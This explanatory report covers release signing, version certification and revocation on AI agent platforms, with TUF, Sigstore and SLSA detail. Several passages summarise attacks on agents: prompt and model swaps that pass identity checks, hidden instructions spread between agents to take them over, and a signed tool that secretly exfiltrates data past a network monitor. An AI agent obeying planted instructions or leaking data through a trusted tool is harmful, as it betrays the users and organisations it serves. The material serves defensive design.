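# Signing releases, certifying versions and revoking access on AI agent platforms

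## What a platform operator signs, certifies and revokes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly plans a step towards a goal, acts through tools such as a database or a web service, and observes the result. An AI agent platform is the software an organisation uses to run agents. It connects the model to its tools, holds the agents' standing instructions and enforces limits on what they may do. Some platforms are hosted services. Many organisations install other platforms themselves, while one body, the operator, publishes the releases and decides which versions and installations may take part in a shared network. Each running installation is a deployment, and deployments that accept messages or tasks from one another form a federation.

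*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) classes such arrangements as federated governance, in which several organisations put agents into a shared environment under common rules and none of them governs the whole. The participants agree the rules among themselves, or a single mediating party, such as a platform operator, sets them. A member usually cannot inspect the model, instructions or logs behind another member's agent. The operator cannot log in to a member's servers and stop an agent, but it can publish signed statements and ship software that acts on them.

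Parts of this arrangement already exist, and others have been proposed. The agent platform Agentverse maintains a global registry of agents' addresses and capabilities, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026). *The Case for a Horizontal Federated AI operating System for Telcos* (2025) proposes a platform for telecoms companies whose core enforces signatures on agent code, with a separate process that certifies agents through compatibility tests and behavioural audits.

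### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a digest. Changing one character of the file gives a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same digest under a modern hash function. A digest is therefore a safer name for a release than a version number such as "4.2", which someone with access to the source repository may be able to move to another file.

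To sign files digitally, the signer generates two linked keys, a secret private key and a public key that anyone may have. The signer usually computes the digest d = H(file) and then the signature s = Sign(private key, d). The verifier, which is the software that checks releases before installing them, computes the digest of the file it received and runs Verify(public key, H(received file), s). The check succeeds only if the file is unchanged and the signature came from the matching private key. Anyone who copies the private key can produce signatures that no verifier can tell from the owner's. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard, warns implementers that the scheme depends on keeping that key secret.

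The verifier still needs to establish whose public key it holds. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) describes the common solution, in which a certificate authority confirms the signer's identity and issues a certificate, a signed statement that ties the signer to a public key. The verifier trusts the authority because the verifier's machine already has the authority's own certificate installed as a trust anchor. Without an authority, the operator has to deliver its public key by a route that recipients already trust. A separate time stamp authority can also record when the signer signed. If the key is stolen and the operator knows when, verifiers can use that record to keep accepting signatures made before the theft and refuse later ones.

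Cooper and colleagues give firmware, drivers, application stores and application software as example uses. Signing works the same way for files on agent platforms, but files only partly determine an agent's behaviour. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that a release of an agent system can include prompts, runtime images, tools, permissions and approval policies. Identifying these components is a separate job from deciding what evidence justifies deploying them. If the operator signs the program but ships the prompts and permission rules as ordinary settings, the signature does not protect them.

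"Certificate" has two meanings in this field. In cryptography, it is a statement that a key belongs to a name, and it implies nothing about quality. In product safety, and in much writing on AI agents, it is a statement that something passed a test. Below, "certified version" always uses the second meaning and refers to a release that a named certifier has declared to meet stated requirements.

### Three statements and three revocations

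An operator makes three kinds of statement about its platform, and people often run them together.

| Statement | Subject | Evidence that a verifier checks | How the operator withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin: "this file came from us" | One file | Release signature | Revokes the signing key |
| Certification: "this version meets our requirements" | Every copy of a version | Signed statement naming the version's digest and the requirements | Revokes the version |
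| Admission: "this deployment may connect" | One running installation | Credential tied to the deployment's own key | Revokes the deployment |

Any of these three statements can be true while the other two are false. If the operator signs an experimental build so that testers can check where they got it, the statement of origin is true, but nobody has certified the build and no deployment running it may connect. If a member writes its own variant of the platform and the certifier tests and approves it, the certification is valid, although the file didn't come from the operator and the member may not yet have applied to connect.

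The remaining case, admission without origin or certification, is the dangerous one. A deployment joins properly and receives its credential, and then its administrator replaces the software. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested similar changes in a simulated federation. They swapped an agent's model or edited its system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model before any task) without changing its key or certificate. Both changes passed every identity check. The undefended system stopped none of the model swaps, and it stopped 27% of the prompt edits only because the model sometimes refused the altered instructions. After the researchers added a check that compared the running model, tools and prompt with approved values, the system stopped every swap and edit. However, the check ran in the same process as the agent, so the experiment did not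 test whether a dishonest host could forge the measurement. The experiment is good evidence that a credential does not reveal what a deployment runs, but much weaker evidence that the problem is easy to fix.

Nguyen and Husain's design also gives a concrete idea of what an admission check involves. A receiving organisation accepts a caller only if all of these hold:

- an authority that the federation accepts issued the certificate;
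- the authority's signature on the certificate verifies;
- the certificate names the key that signed the request;
- the issuing authority belongs to the organisation that the certificate names;
- the certificate is within its validity dates;
- nobody has revoked the caller's identifier.

Each organisation in their federation runs its own authority, so there is no central operator. If an operator led the federation, it would issue the credentials or approve their issuers, and the fourth check would change accordingly.

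Because the statements are about different things, withdrawing one is a poor substitute for withdrawing another. Revoking a signing key casts doubt on every file it ever signed, including good ones. Revoking a version affects every deployment that runs it, even if the owner has done nothing wrong. Revoking one deployment leaves the same flawed version running everywhere else. Operators therefore need to record which kind of revocation they are making and why. For web certificates, Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Reasons* limits certificate authorities to a fixed list of reasons, including key compromise and changed affiliation. Before that policy, some authorities gave the same reason code for every revocation, others gave none, and some revoked certificates without telling the customer beforehand.

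A revocation also has to reach the systems that act on it. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent whose owner lowers its spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. Because the agent checked its authority only at the start, it closes the deal above the new limit. Similarly, a verifier that checks a deployment's status only when a connection opens will miss a revocation made while the connection is open.

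### An invented federation

The following example is invented, and later sections reuse it. A federation has 200 deployments run by 60 organisations. Of the deployments, 140 use version 4.2 and the other 60 use version 4.3. Both versions are certified.

The operator released version 4.3 through its normal process. Its developers approved the source code, and a build system turned it into a package containing the program, the default prompts, the tool definitions and the permission rules. The operator's signing staff checked that the requesters were authorized to ask for a signature, and two of the staff approved the request. The signing system then signed the package's digest. Next the certifier, in this case a team inside the operator, ran its tests and published a signed statement that the package with this digest met the platform's requirements. At each deployment that chose to upgrade,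 the verifier computed the digest of the download, checked the release signature against its trust anchor, confirmed that the certification was in force and installed the package. Each upgraded deployment kept its existing admission credential. Administrators at the other 140 deployments postponed the upgrade.

Some weeks later a researcher finds a flaw in 4.2: a specially worded message from another deployment makes an agent use a tool without the approval step. Version 4.3 does not have the flaw. The operator revokes the certification of 4.2. It has no reason to revoke its signing key, because 4.2 did come from the operator, and revoking the key could make verifiers reject 4.3 as well. None of the 140 deployments has misbehaved either. But if every verifier acts at once, 70% of the federation loses its connections within minutes, along with any business that runs over them. Allowing a week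 for upgrades would give attackers a week to exploit the flaw. The other deployments also need a way to learn which version a peer is running, and the peer's own claim is weak evidence.

In the same month, one of the 60 deployments on 4.3 starts sending thousands of abusive requests with hidden instructions meant to take over the agents that read them. The version is fine, and the other 59 deployments run it without trouble. The operator revokes that one deployment's admission, but the revocation is complete only when the other 199 deployments have stopped accepting its messages. The exposure window is the time from the first abusive request to that moment.

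If the organisation can enrol again under a new key, the abuser can return the same day. Reid and colleagues note the same weakness in reputation systems, which work only where identities persist. The operator could revoke the whole organisation instead, but that would also cut off its other deployments (60 organisations with 200 deployments have a little over three each on average). In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, refusing all traffic from a revoked partner organisation raised the share of its attacks that the system stopped from 37% to 93%.

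The organisation may also be innocent, because hidden instructions can spread from agent to agent and its deployment may only be passing them on. One risk assessment that Reid and colleagues cite counted 506 attempts to plant such instructions within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. The operator is right to cut the deployment off in either case, but what it owes the deployment's owner afterwards depends heavily on whether the owner is innocent.

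### How the operator itself can fail

So far the operator has been honest, competent and in control of its keys. Each of those assumptions can break.

- A thief copies the signing key, or obtains a certificate in the operator's name. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1553.002 Code Signing*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, notes that the result is a valid signature. The origin statement is then false, and every verifier accepts it.
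- An attacker hijacks the build. The key stays safe and the source code stays clean, but the build machine produces something else. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of an industry framework for supply-chain security, describes a malicious build that waits on a shared machine for a legitimate one and swaps its source files. The operator then signs the poisoned package itself.
- An insider abuses legitimate access. In one of SLSA's examples an administrator switches off the review requirement, pushes a change and switches the requirement back on. Requiring two people to approve helps against one dishonest employee. SLSA concedes that it does not currently address two who collude.
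- The operator makes a mistake. It certifies a flawed version, or it revokes the wrong deployment.
- A court or a government compels the operator to sign an altered release, or to cut off an organisation that has broken no rule of the federation.

Attackers have already published malicious releases of LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call language models, under its real publisher's name. Engineers give less attention to legal compulsion. Cooper and colleagues do not include it among their five threats to a code-signing system, although "signing of unauthorized or malicious code" would cover one possible outcome. Compulsion is also the hardest failure to detect from outside, because the right people use the right key through the right procedure. The same is true when an operator as a whole turns malicious. According to SLSA, its controls cannot directly mitigate a producer who sets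 out to harm users, so those users must rely on other grounds for trust, such as the producer's legal or reputational incentives.

Wrongful revocation is also one of these failures, even though nobody installs anything harmful. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* lists a similar case in ordinary software, the removal of the Mimemagic package by its producer, as a threat to availability. A federation is more exposed to this threat than a package repository, because a deployment that loses admission loses its connections at once, while someone who has already downloaded a package can often keep using it.

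Concentrating power in one operator also removes a safeguard that Nguyen and Husain had. They tested a certificate in which one member's authority vouched for an organisation it did not own, as a compromised authority might. The undefended system stopped 75% of these attempts, and a rule that each authority may vouch only for its own organisation stopped all of them. That rule cannot stop any credential issued by a single operator that may vouch for everyone.

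### Who should certify, and when should a certificate lapse?

In the invented federation, the operator writes the software, certifies it and controls admission. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to be uneasy about combining these roles. It defines certification infrastructure as the tools for making, verifying and revoking certificates for agents. These certificates carry claims about an agent's behaviour or properties: which tools it can use, how capable it is after modification, how much autonomy its user has authorised and how it handles sensitive data. The claims are usually about an agent instance, meaning one agent set up for one user with its own memory and tools. An instance is narrower than a version, so two deployments of version 4.3 can host instances that deserve quite different certificates.

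Chan and colleagues leave most of the design open, and their questions apply directly to an operator:

- Who should make each claim, and how could others verify it?
- How can a counterparty tell that a certificate belongs to the instance it is dealing with?
- Under what conditions should someone revoke a certificate? A claim about future behaviour may go out of date the longer the agent runs.
- What oversight or transparency should certifiers themselves face?
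- What recourse should exist if a certificate contains a mistake, or if someone has compromised it?

They also advise that a certificate should claim only what someone can feasibly know about an agent. It can say that the agent passed certain tests on a certain date, but given the state of the science, it probably can't say that the agent will never break a safety rule. A certifier who promises that gives members a false sense of security.

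The worry about certifiers has a precedent in TRUSTe, later TrustARC, which sold privacy certification to websites and claimed to verify their privacy policies. Research that Chan and colleagues cite found that it often did not verify them, and that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Certification attracted the sites that most needed to look respectable. A platform operator has a somewhat different incentive, since a bad version damages its own federation. But it also wants its releases out on time, and the certifier in the example works for the same employer as the developers.

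Reid and colleagues recommend that a federation's agreement name arbitrators and standards of evidence for disputed transactions between agents. The same clause could cover disputed revocations. Reid and colleagues warn that such procedures run only at human speed, so an organisation that the operator cut off by mistake would stay disconnected while the arbitrators reviewed the case.

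## Release signing that tolerates a stolen key

### What one stolen key allows

In the invented federation, a thief who copies the operator's one signing key and can also answer a deployment's requests for updates can install any program there. Answering those requests is not very hard. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) lists several ways to do it, such as tampering with the lookups that turn a server's name into an address, or running a mirror (a third-party server that carries copies of the files).

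In August 2008 an attacker broke into the server on which Fedora, a Linux distribution, signed its packages. A passphrase protected the key, but staff typed it on that server, where an intruder could have recorded it. Fedora then sent out a new key in a package signed with the suspect one, but a thief with the old key could have sent out a fake key the same way. Around the same time an attacker reached a signing system at Red Hat, which makes another Linux distribution. Red Hat believes its key stayed safe because custom hardware held it, but the attacker still got several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote-login program, signed with that key. Red Hat had no secure way to make its users' machines stop trusting those packages. Samuel and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can get arbitrary files signed is as dangerous as one who holds the key, since a verifier can't tell the difference.

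They also compared 16 update systems and configurations, including Ubuntu's, Firefox's and Google's. Every system that signed files relied on a single key's signature. None used signed files to show that its information about updates was recent. Most relied on the encrypted connection with the server for this, and four did not protect it. The programming-language library managers they examined authenticated nothing. These findings describe the software of 2010, so they are better evidence of which mistakes designers make than of how common those mistakes are now.

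Encrypted connections are a weak substitute for signed files. The connection's private key sits on a public-facing server, and the verifier relies on an outside certificate authority, which an impostor can trick or a government can force into issuing a false certificate.

### Four roles with separate keys

Samuel and colleagues proposed The Update Framework (TUF), which grew out of the updater for the Tor anonymity network. TUF splits the work of the single key among four roles. Each role has its own keys and threshold, and signs its own metadata, a small file with a version number and an expiry date. The TUF specification defines the roles, and the TUF *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests the lifetimes below.

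| Role | Contents of its metadata | Where its keys belong | Usual lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Public keys and threshold for every role, including root | Offline | 1 year |
| Targets | Digest and size of each file that verifiers may install | Offline | 1 year |
| Snapshot | Current version number of all targets metadata | Offline or online | 1 day |
| Timestamp | Version number and digest of the current snapshot metadata | Online | 1 day |

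An automated process can use an online key without a person. An offline key stays on a separate machine or in special hardware until its holder needs it. The timestamp role has to sign every day, so it signs from a networked machine. TUF gives its key very little authority because such machines are easier to break into. The specification forbids online keys for any role that verifiers ultimately trust for the files they install.

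The project's documents conflict on the snapshot key. The specification calls for keeping it offline, while the *Frequently Asked Questions* allow it online so that a repository can publish continuously. An operator that releases every few weeks could keep the key offline, but a one-day lifetime would require someone to fetch the key every day. In practice, the snapshot key will probably be kept online, often beside the timestamp key.

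TUF can protect any kind of file, so its targets can include prompts, tool definitions and permission rules as well as programs. The targets role can also delegate signing, so the operator could let one member's key sign only files under "tools/acme/". A thief with that key could then forge only that member's tools. Samuel and colleagues tried this in a prototype for PyPI, the main repository of Python libraries, with a separate delegation for each of more than 8,000 libraries. The snapshot metadata grew to about 1.5 MB, or 460 KB compressed, close to the 446 KB that the existing installer already downloaded on each run. For a federation of 60 organisations, the extra metadata would be negligible.

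### The verifier's checks in order

The specification lays down this sequence for each update:

1. The verifier records the time, which it will use for every expiry check, and loads the root metadata it already trusts. The first copy came with the platform software.
2. If it holds root version N, it asks for version N+1. It accepts the new version only if a threshold of the keys in version N and a threshold of the keys in version N+1 both signed it. It repeats this until the repository has no newer version, then checks that the latest root has not expired.
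3. It downloads the timestamp metadata and checks the signatures against the keys in the root. It refuses metadata that has expired, that has a lower version number than the last it saw, or that points to an older snapshot. If the version number has not changed, the update ends there.
4. It downloads the snapshot metadata, which must match the timestamp metadata. It checks signatures and expiry, and refuses the snapshot if any targets metadata has gone back to a lower version or disappeared from the list.
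5. It downloads the targets metadata, compares it with the snapshot, and again checks signatures and expiry.
6. It looks up the file it wants, following delegations if necessary, downloads no more than the stated size and compares the digest. Only then does the installer receive the file.

Two signatures from the same key count as one towards a threshold. The size limits stop a hostile server from filling the disk with an endless download. The verifier checks the root first so that it drops a stolen key before it considers anything that key has signed.

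### Rollback, freeze and mix-and-match attacks

The Update Framework's *Security* page lists ten kinds of attack on update systems. Three of them use only files that the operator signed, so an ordinary signature check passes.

In a rollback attack, the attacker offers a deployment old metadata that lists version 4.2 as the latest release. If the deployment installs 4.2, the attacker can exploit the known flaw in that version. The version checks in steps 3 and 4 stop this, because the verifier stores the highest numbers it has seen. A newly installed deployment has no stored numbers, so it depends on expiry dates.

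TUF's rollback protection is limited because the verifier compares versions of the metadata, not of the software. A deployment can therefore still install version 4.2 if the current targets metadata lists it. To prevent this, the operator has to remove or mark the entry. Morphir's *Tool release metadata v1*, a 2026 design from an open-source project outside AI, adds a signed status to each release. A "yanked" release is still available to anyone who asks for that exact version. A "revoked" release will not install, and an installed copy will not start once the deployment has learned of the revocation.

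A freeze attack keeps a deployment on its current version. The attacker keeps replaying the same metadata so that the deployment doesn't detect version 4.3, which gives the attacker more time to exploit 4.2. Because of the expiry dates, the verifier can detect a problem once the timestamp metadata expires, normally within a day. The deployment still doesn't get the update, since an attacker who controls the connection can always block it. An attacker who can set back the machine's clock can also prolong the freeze.

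TUF leaves whoever integrates it to decide what a platform should do when metadata expires. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from a project that provides signing tools for open-source software, calls expiring timestamps by far the most controversial part of TUF. Users ignore warnings, and if the operator's own timestamp service fails, every verifier issues a warning at once. The post advises refreshing timestamps two or three times as often as necessary and alerting staff at each failure. Under Morphir's rules, expired metadata blocks new installations but leaves installed releases running. That seems the right default for an agent platform too, since otherwise an outage at the operator would halt all 200 deployments. However, a frozen deployment then keeps running 4.2, so the rest of the federation needs some other way to refuse its connections.

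Mix-and-match attacks matter when an operator ships parts of a release separately. Suppose the program and its permission rules are separate files, and different teams sign the metadata for each. An attacker could serve the new program with the old rules, so that the deployment runs a combination nobody tested, perhaps with a new tool that the old rules do not restrict. The snapshot metadata lists the versions that belong together, and steps 4 and 5 reject any other combination.

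All this assumes an attacker without keys. Samuel and colleagues also worked out what each stolen role adds:

- With the timestamp keys alone, the attacker can prolong a freeze until the snapshot, targets or root metadata expires, whichever comes first.
- With the timestamp and snapshot keys, the attacker can also mix versions, and only the targets and root metadata limit a freeze.
- With the targets keys alone, the attacker gains nothing immediately. Malicious files require the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys together.
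- With a threshold of root keys, the attacker can do everything.

An attacker who steals every key on the online server still cannot install their own program, but they can freeze a deployment for a period that depends on the metadata lifetimes. Under the lifetimes in the *Frequently Asked Questions*, the freeze could last up to a year. Morphir gives targets metadata at most 30 days, which cuts the maximum to a month. However, Morphir lets snapshot metadata remain valid for 7 days instead of 1, so an attacker with only the timestamp key can freeze a deployment for longer.

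An attacker who has stolen a key can also sabotage the recovery with a fast-forward attack, raising the version numbers so far that the operator's later, genuine metadata looks like a rollback. The specification therefore requires verifiers to delete their stored timestamp and snapshot metadata whenever the root replaces either role's keys.

The separation of roles also depends on implementation details. Unicode, the standard encoding for text, can write some accented letters in more than one way, and Morphir's format converted these to a single form before checking a signature. Someone with only the online keys could therefore have served targets text that differed from what the offline key signed. In November 2026 Morphir's maintainers decided that every verifier must refuse text that is not already in the standard form. Their own Rust client did not yet apply the rule.

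### Replacing a stolen key

If a thief takes one targets key, the root holders sign a new root version that omits it and lists a replacement. Each verifier fetches this version in step 2, without needing a certificate authority or a separate revocation list. The root holders replace stolen timestamp and snapshot keys the same way.

Root key holders replace a stolen root key by signing a new root version. Suppose root version 7 lists five root keys and requires three signatures, and someone steals one key. Version 8 swaps that key for a new one and needs three signatures from the old list and three from the new. The four unaffected holders are on both lists, so any three of them can satisfy both conditions. A deployment that has been switched off for two years catches up by fetching and checking versions 8, 9, 10 and so on in order, so the operator has to keep every old root version available.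 To limit the work, Morphir's clients stop after 32 new roots in one refresh and ask the user to retry.

An attacker who controls what a deployment downloads can withhold version 8 without any key. The deployment then keeps trusting the stolen key until some metadata that the thief cannot re-sign expires. Expiry dates therefore limit how long a deployment is exposed, even if the operator's revocation never reaches it.

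The procedure fails when a thief holds a threshold of root keys, three in this example. The thief can sign a version 8 that lists only his own keys. It passes every check, and a verifier that accepts it will then reject everything the real operator signs. The operator can publish its own, equally valid version 8, but each verifier will accept whichever it receives first. The system itself has no way to determine which version is the operator's, because the root keys were the final evidence of who the operator is.

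Recovery then has to go through a channel that does not depend on those keys. The Update Framework advises operators to assume that attackers have taken over the affected machines, and warns that safe recovery is nearly impossible. In the invented federation, the operator would have to reach the administrators at 60 organisations through a channel they already trust, give them the new root file, have them confirm its digest and persuade them to rebuild any machine that might have accepted the false one. Contact details and a confirmation procedure agreed in advance would be more useful at that point than any cryptography.

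Losing keys can have the same effect as theft. If fires and forgotten passwords make three of the five root keys unusable, the remaining two holders can never sign version 8. The old root eventually expires, and the operator has to start again with a new root distributed out of band.

### How many signatures to require

Suppose each of five keys has a probability p = 0.05 of being stolen in a year, and the thefts are independent. An attacker then holds exactly i keys with probability C(5, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ⁱ, where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i keys from five. This gives 0.7738 for no keys, 0.2036 for one and 0.0214 for two. The attacker therefore holds at least two keys with probability 1 − 0.7738 − 0.2036 = 0.0226, or about 2.3%, and at least three with probability about 0.12%.

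A higher threshold also makes it harder for the operator to sign. The last column below assumes that each holder is unreachable 10% of the time, again independently.

| Signatures required, of 5 | Attacker has enough keys | Operator cannot sign at a given moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Letting any one of five keys sign is much riskier than using a single key, which has a 5% risk, because a thief can target the most careless holder. Requiring all five signatures would leave the operator unable to ship an urgent fix about two times in five. Requiring three of five looks like a good compromise for the root role, which rarely signs and can usually wait a day, but it is less clearly right for the targets role, which has to approve emergency releases.

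Samuel and colleagues recommend signature thresholds for the root and targets roles and a single key for each of the other roles. For small projects, they accept two signatures from two holders. On the assumptions above, that leaves a theft risk of 0.25%, but the operator cannot sign 19% of the time, and permanently losing one root key would end the chain of root versions. Adding a third holder seems worth the trouble, because requiring two of three signatures raises the theft risk only to 0.7% and reduces the time the operator cannot sign to 2.8%. Morphir requires at least two root signatures for its official repository but only one for targets, so an attacker who stole one targets key and broke into the online server could publish malicious files there.

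The probabilities are invented, and Samuel and colleagues warn that nobody can put clear numbers on the risk to a key. The weakest assumption is that thefts of different keys are independent. If three of the five holders back up their keys to the same company cloud account, and that account also has a 5% chance of being stolen, one theft yields three keys. The chance that an attacker reaches a threshold of three then rises from 0.12% to 5%, the same as with a single key. If only two holders share the account, the chance is about 0.7%, six times the figure for independent keys.

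Key holders with separate accounts may still log in through the same identity provider or have their laptops managed by the same administrator. Samuel and colleagues recommend separate systems and different passwords. They also suggest generating the keys with different software, since a flaw in one key generator could make all of its keys guessable.

A court order is an extreme case of a shared weakness, because a single order can reach all five holders if they work for the operator in one country. With a threshold of three signatures, the operator could employ two holders and find the other three elsewhere, so that nobody could compel a release through the operator's staff alone. But the three outsiders could then sign a release without the operator, and every release would need at least one of their signatures.

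An attacker can also collect keys one by one over time. If the 5% risk applies each year and the operator never replaces its keys, the chance that a thief has three of the five after three years is about 2.3%. Replacing all five every year lowers the three-year risk to about 0.35%. The holders must also destroy the old private keys, because a deployment that has not yet updated still trusts them.

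### When authorised signers approve a malicious file

The table does not apply if authorized signers sign a malicious file. Samuel and colleagues assume that a project's internal processes are secure and leave them out of scope. Suppose an attacker has altered the build system so that it adds a hidden routine to version 4.4. Three signers each check that the package's digest matches the one the build system reports, then sign. Every verifier installs the package. More signatures would help only if the signers checked different things, for instance by each building the package from source on a separate machine. Two-person approval also failed at LiteLLM, as a later section describes. Build records and public logs, the subject of the next section, give outsiders some chance of noticing the tampering.

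Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, tested this problem on tools for AI agents. In their set-up, a publisher signs each release, TUF-style metadata identifies the current one, and the machine running the agent accepts only that publisher's key. They wrote a tool that correctly reads text from scanned documents but secretly keeps data from earlier calls and attaches it to its next request to a permitted server. With signature checks alone, the data leaked in all three trials. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which restricts the servers a tool may contact, blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted server but missed this leak every time.

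The researchers' defence runs each call in fresh copies of the tool, and each copy gets only the data that its destination is allowed to receive. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, but they designed both the attacks and the defence, so that result deserves some caution. The finding that signature checks fail needs much less caution, because a signature covers a hidden routine just as it covers the rest of the file. Operators need signed releases and limits on what tools can do while running.

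### Who uses TUF in 2026

As of January 2026, the *Getting started* page of The Update Framework (TUF) lists TUF-based systems for artifact repositories, automated build services, cars, web browsers and source code archives. It names no AI agent platform or model registry.

Some agent software may depend on TUF indirectly. According to The Update Framework's *News*, Sigstore adopted TUF in 2021 to protect its trust root, the set of keys its users trust from the start. Package documentation on Socket describes a JavaScript library that fetches those keys from a TUF repository, starting from a root built into the library. If a platform checks its releases with this library, TUF protects the Sigstore keys it uses but does not automatically protect the platform's own releases against rollback or freeze attacks.

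Research on agent software mostly treats TUF as something a designer could add. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) suggests using it for updates within a single AI package registry. It also notes that TUF does not establish which registry has authority over a package's name. If a deployment installs tools from several registries and two offer the same name, the platform has to decide which to trust. Aun and colleagues mention TUF-style metadata as part of establishing trust in agent tools, but name no platform that uses it. A private or poorly documented deployment of TUF may exist, but there is no good evidence of one.

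At least one popular agent platform had much less protection than TUF offers. OpenClaw is an open-source agent framework whose users add "skills", bundles of instructions and scripts, from a community registry called ClawHub. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) found that OpenClaw wrote downloaded skills into its workspace without checking a signature or a list of digests. The risk extends beyond the skill itself, because installing one skill can run install commands for several other package managers (*skills registry threat models*, 2026).

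Adoption has been slow even where the need was clear. The Update Framework's *Timeline* dates the first proposal to protect PyPI with TUF to 2013, and the Python Software Foundation held its first key-signing ceremony in October 2020. PyPI was a hard case because it had to accommodate thousands of independent publishers. An operator that publishes all the releases and ships the verifier with them has a much easier job.

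## Build records and public logs that let outsiders check the operator

The three key holders who approved the poisoned version 4.4 had no evidence of how the build system made the file. The deployments also lacked this evidence, and a valid signature on one deployment's file didn't show whether the other 199 had received the same file. Signed build records and public logs can supply some of the missing evidence, and Sigstore, which uses TUF, provides tools for both.

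### Signing without a long-lived key

Sigstore's "keyless" signing does use a key, but only for a few minutes. Suppose the operator builds version 4.4 on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated builds. Sigstore's *Threat Model* and *Overview* describe these steps:

1. The build job generates a new pair of keys.
2. It obtains an identity token from GitHub, a signed statement of which repository and workflow (the file that lists the build's steps) the job belongs to. A person signing by hand would log in with an account instead.
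3. It sends the token and the new public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
4. Fulcio checks the token and drafts a certificate that ties the key to the identity. It enters the draft in a public log of certificates and adds the log's signed receipt to the final certificate.
5. The job signs the package and discards the private key.
6. It sends the package's digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log of signatures, and gets back a signed timestamp.

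The certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to noze's *Sigstore GA*. A deployment may install the package three months later, so its verifier can't require an unexpired certificate. Instead, it uses Rekor's timestamp to check that the job signed the package during those ten minutes.

An attacker who breaks in the next day finds no key to steal, but every deployment now depends on Fulcio and GitHub, much as web browsers depend on certificate authorities. According to Sigstore's analysis, an attacker who takes over one account can sign whatever verifiers trust that account to sign. An attacker who takes over the identity provider gets every account there, and one who takes over Fulcio can sign in anyone's name. An operator that already keeps its targets keys offline probably shouldn't replace them with keyless signing, but it could use keyless signing for the build and still require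 the offline keys for the release.

### The identity a verifier should expect

Anyone with an account at an accepted identity provider can get a valid certificate. An attacker can copy the platform's source code to a new repository, add a backdoor and build a "version 4.4" there. The package will have a genuine signature, a genuine certificate and entries in both logs. Only the repository's name will be wrong, so the verifier has to check all of the following:

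- the signature matches the package and the public key in the certificate;
- Fulcio issued the certificate;
- the certificate names the expected repository and workflow, and the expected identity provider vouched for them;
- both logs contain the relevant entries;
- Rekor's timestamp falls within the certificate's validity.

In an example from Sigstore, a user verifies a Java library by specifying GitHub Actions as the expected identity provider and the library's own repository as the expected source. This check accepts any workflow in the repository, which may be too loose for an agent platform because a workflow meant for testing outsiders' contributions could then sign a release. The operator should also name the release workflow and the branch.

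The verifier also needs a safe source for the expected identity. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* describes a user who trusts the first identity seen for a package and investigates if a later release has a different one. This approach doesn't help if the first download was malicious. A platform operator can do better by putting the expected identity in TUF metadata, so nobody can change it without the offline keys.

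PyPI explains that even the right identity shows only that someone had access to it while building the package. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) describes a shared catalogue of agents in which signing is optional. Verifiers for this and other systems that make signing optional need a rule for unsigned records.

### Build records and the SLSA levels

Provenance ties a package to the process that made it. In the format that SLSA recommends, the record names the builder, the type of build and the parameters that someone outside the build could set, including the source repository. SLSA grades builds by how hard it is to falsify this record. SLSA's *Build: Track Basics* defines four levels:

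| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | A record exists, possibly incomplete or unsigned | Mistakes |
| L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing secrets away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

Some papers still use an older scale, on which level 4 also required two-person review. SLSA now treats source code in a separate track.

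The step from L2 to L3 matters because at L2, one build may be able to leave files in a shared cache for another to use, and code inside a build may be able to reach the credentials that sign its record. Attackers used both weaknesses against the TanStack JavaScript libraries in May 2026, and SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the malicious packages carried accurate provenance.

A verifier has to compare the build record with the expected values. Suppose developers test the platform using a build option that leaves out the approval step, and an attacker who can start a build sets that option. The repository, builder and signature are all correct, so the verifier can detect the attack only by checking the parameters. SLSA's *Build: Verifying artifacts* therefore recommends rejecting a package if its record contains any unrecognised parameter.

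L3 assumes that the build platform is honest. Each verifier keeps a list of the builders it trusts and the highest level it accepts from each. If the agent platform's operator also runs the build machines, a court can order it to produce a false record along with the altered release. Running the builds on another company's service makes this harder because the operator's staff can't write the record. However, a court may have power over that company too.

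Checking every record takes a lot of work, and SLSA suggests that a trusted party check the records once and publish a signed summary. That would save effort at 200 deployments, but if the operator signs the summary, the members have to trust the operator again.

### Rebuilding a release independently

A build is reproducible if repeating it with the same inputs gives the same output, bit for bit. Suppose three of the 60 organisations rebuild version 4.4 from its published source on their own machines. If the operator's build system inserted a hidden routine, their digest will differ from the operator's. Verifiers could require the operator's signature plus matching digests from two of the three organisations.

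The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, requires something similar of projects that build and sign their releases on automated services. These projects must document how they independently rebuild each release, and follow that procedure every time.

Rebuilding catches a corrupted build but not a backdoor in the source code, because every rebuild will include the backdoor too. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* says the rebuilders must be independent, since one flaw in shared pipeline software could let an attacker compromise all of them. An operator with closed source code has to show it to the rebuilders or run several separate build teams itself. The second option is weak for an agent platform because one court order can compel all the teams.

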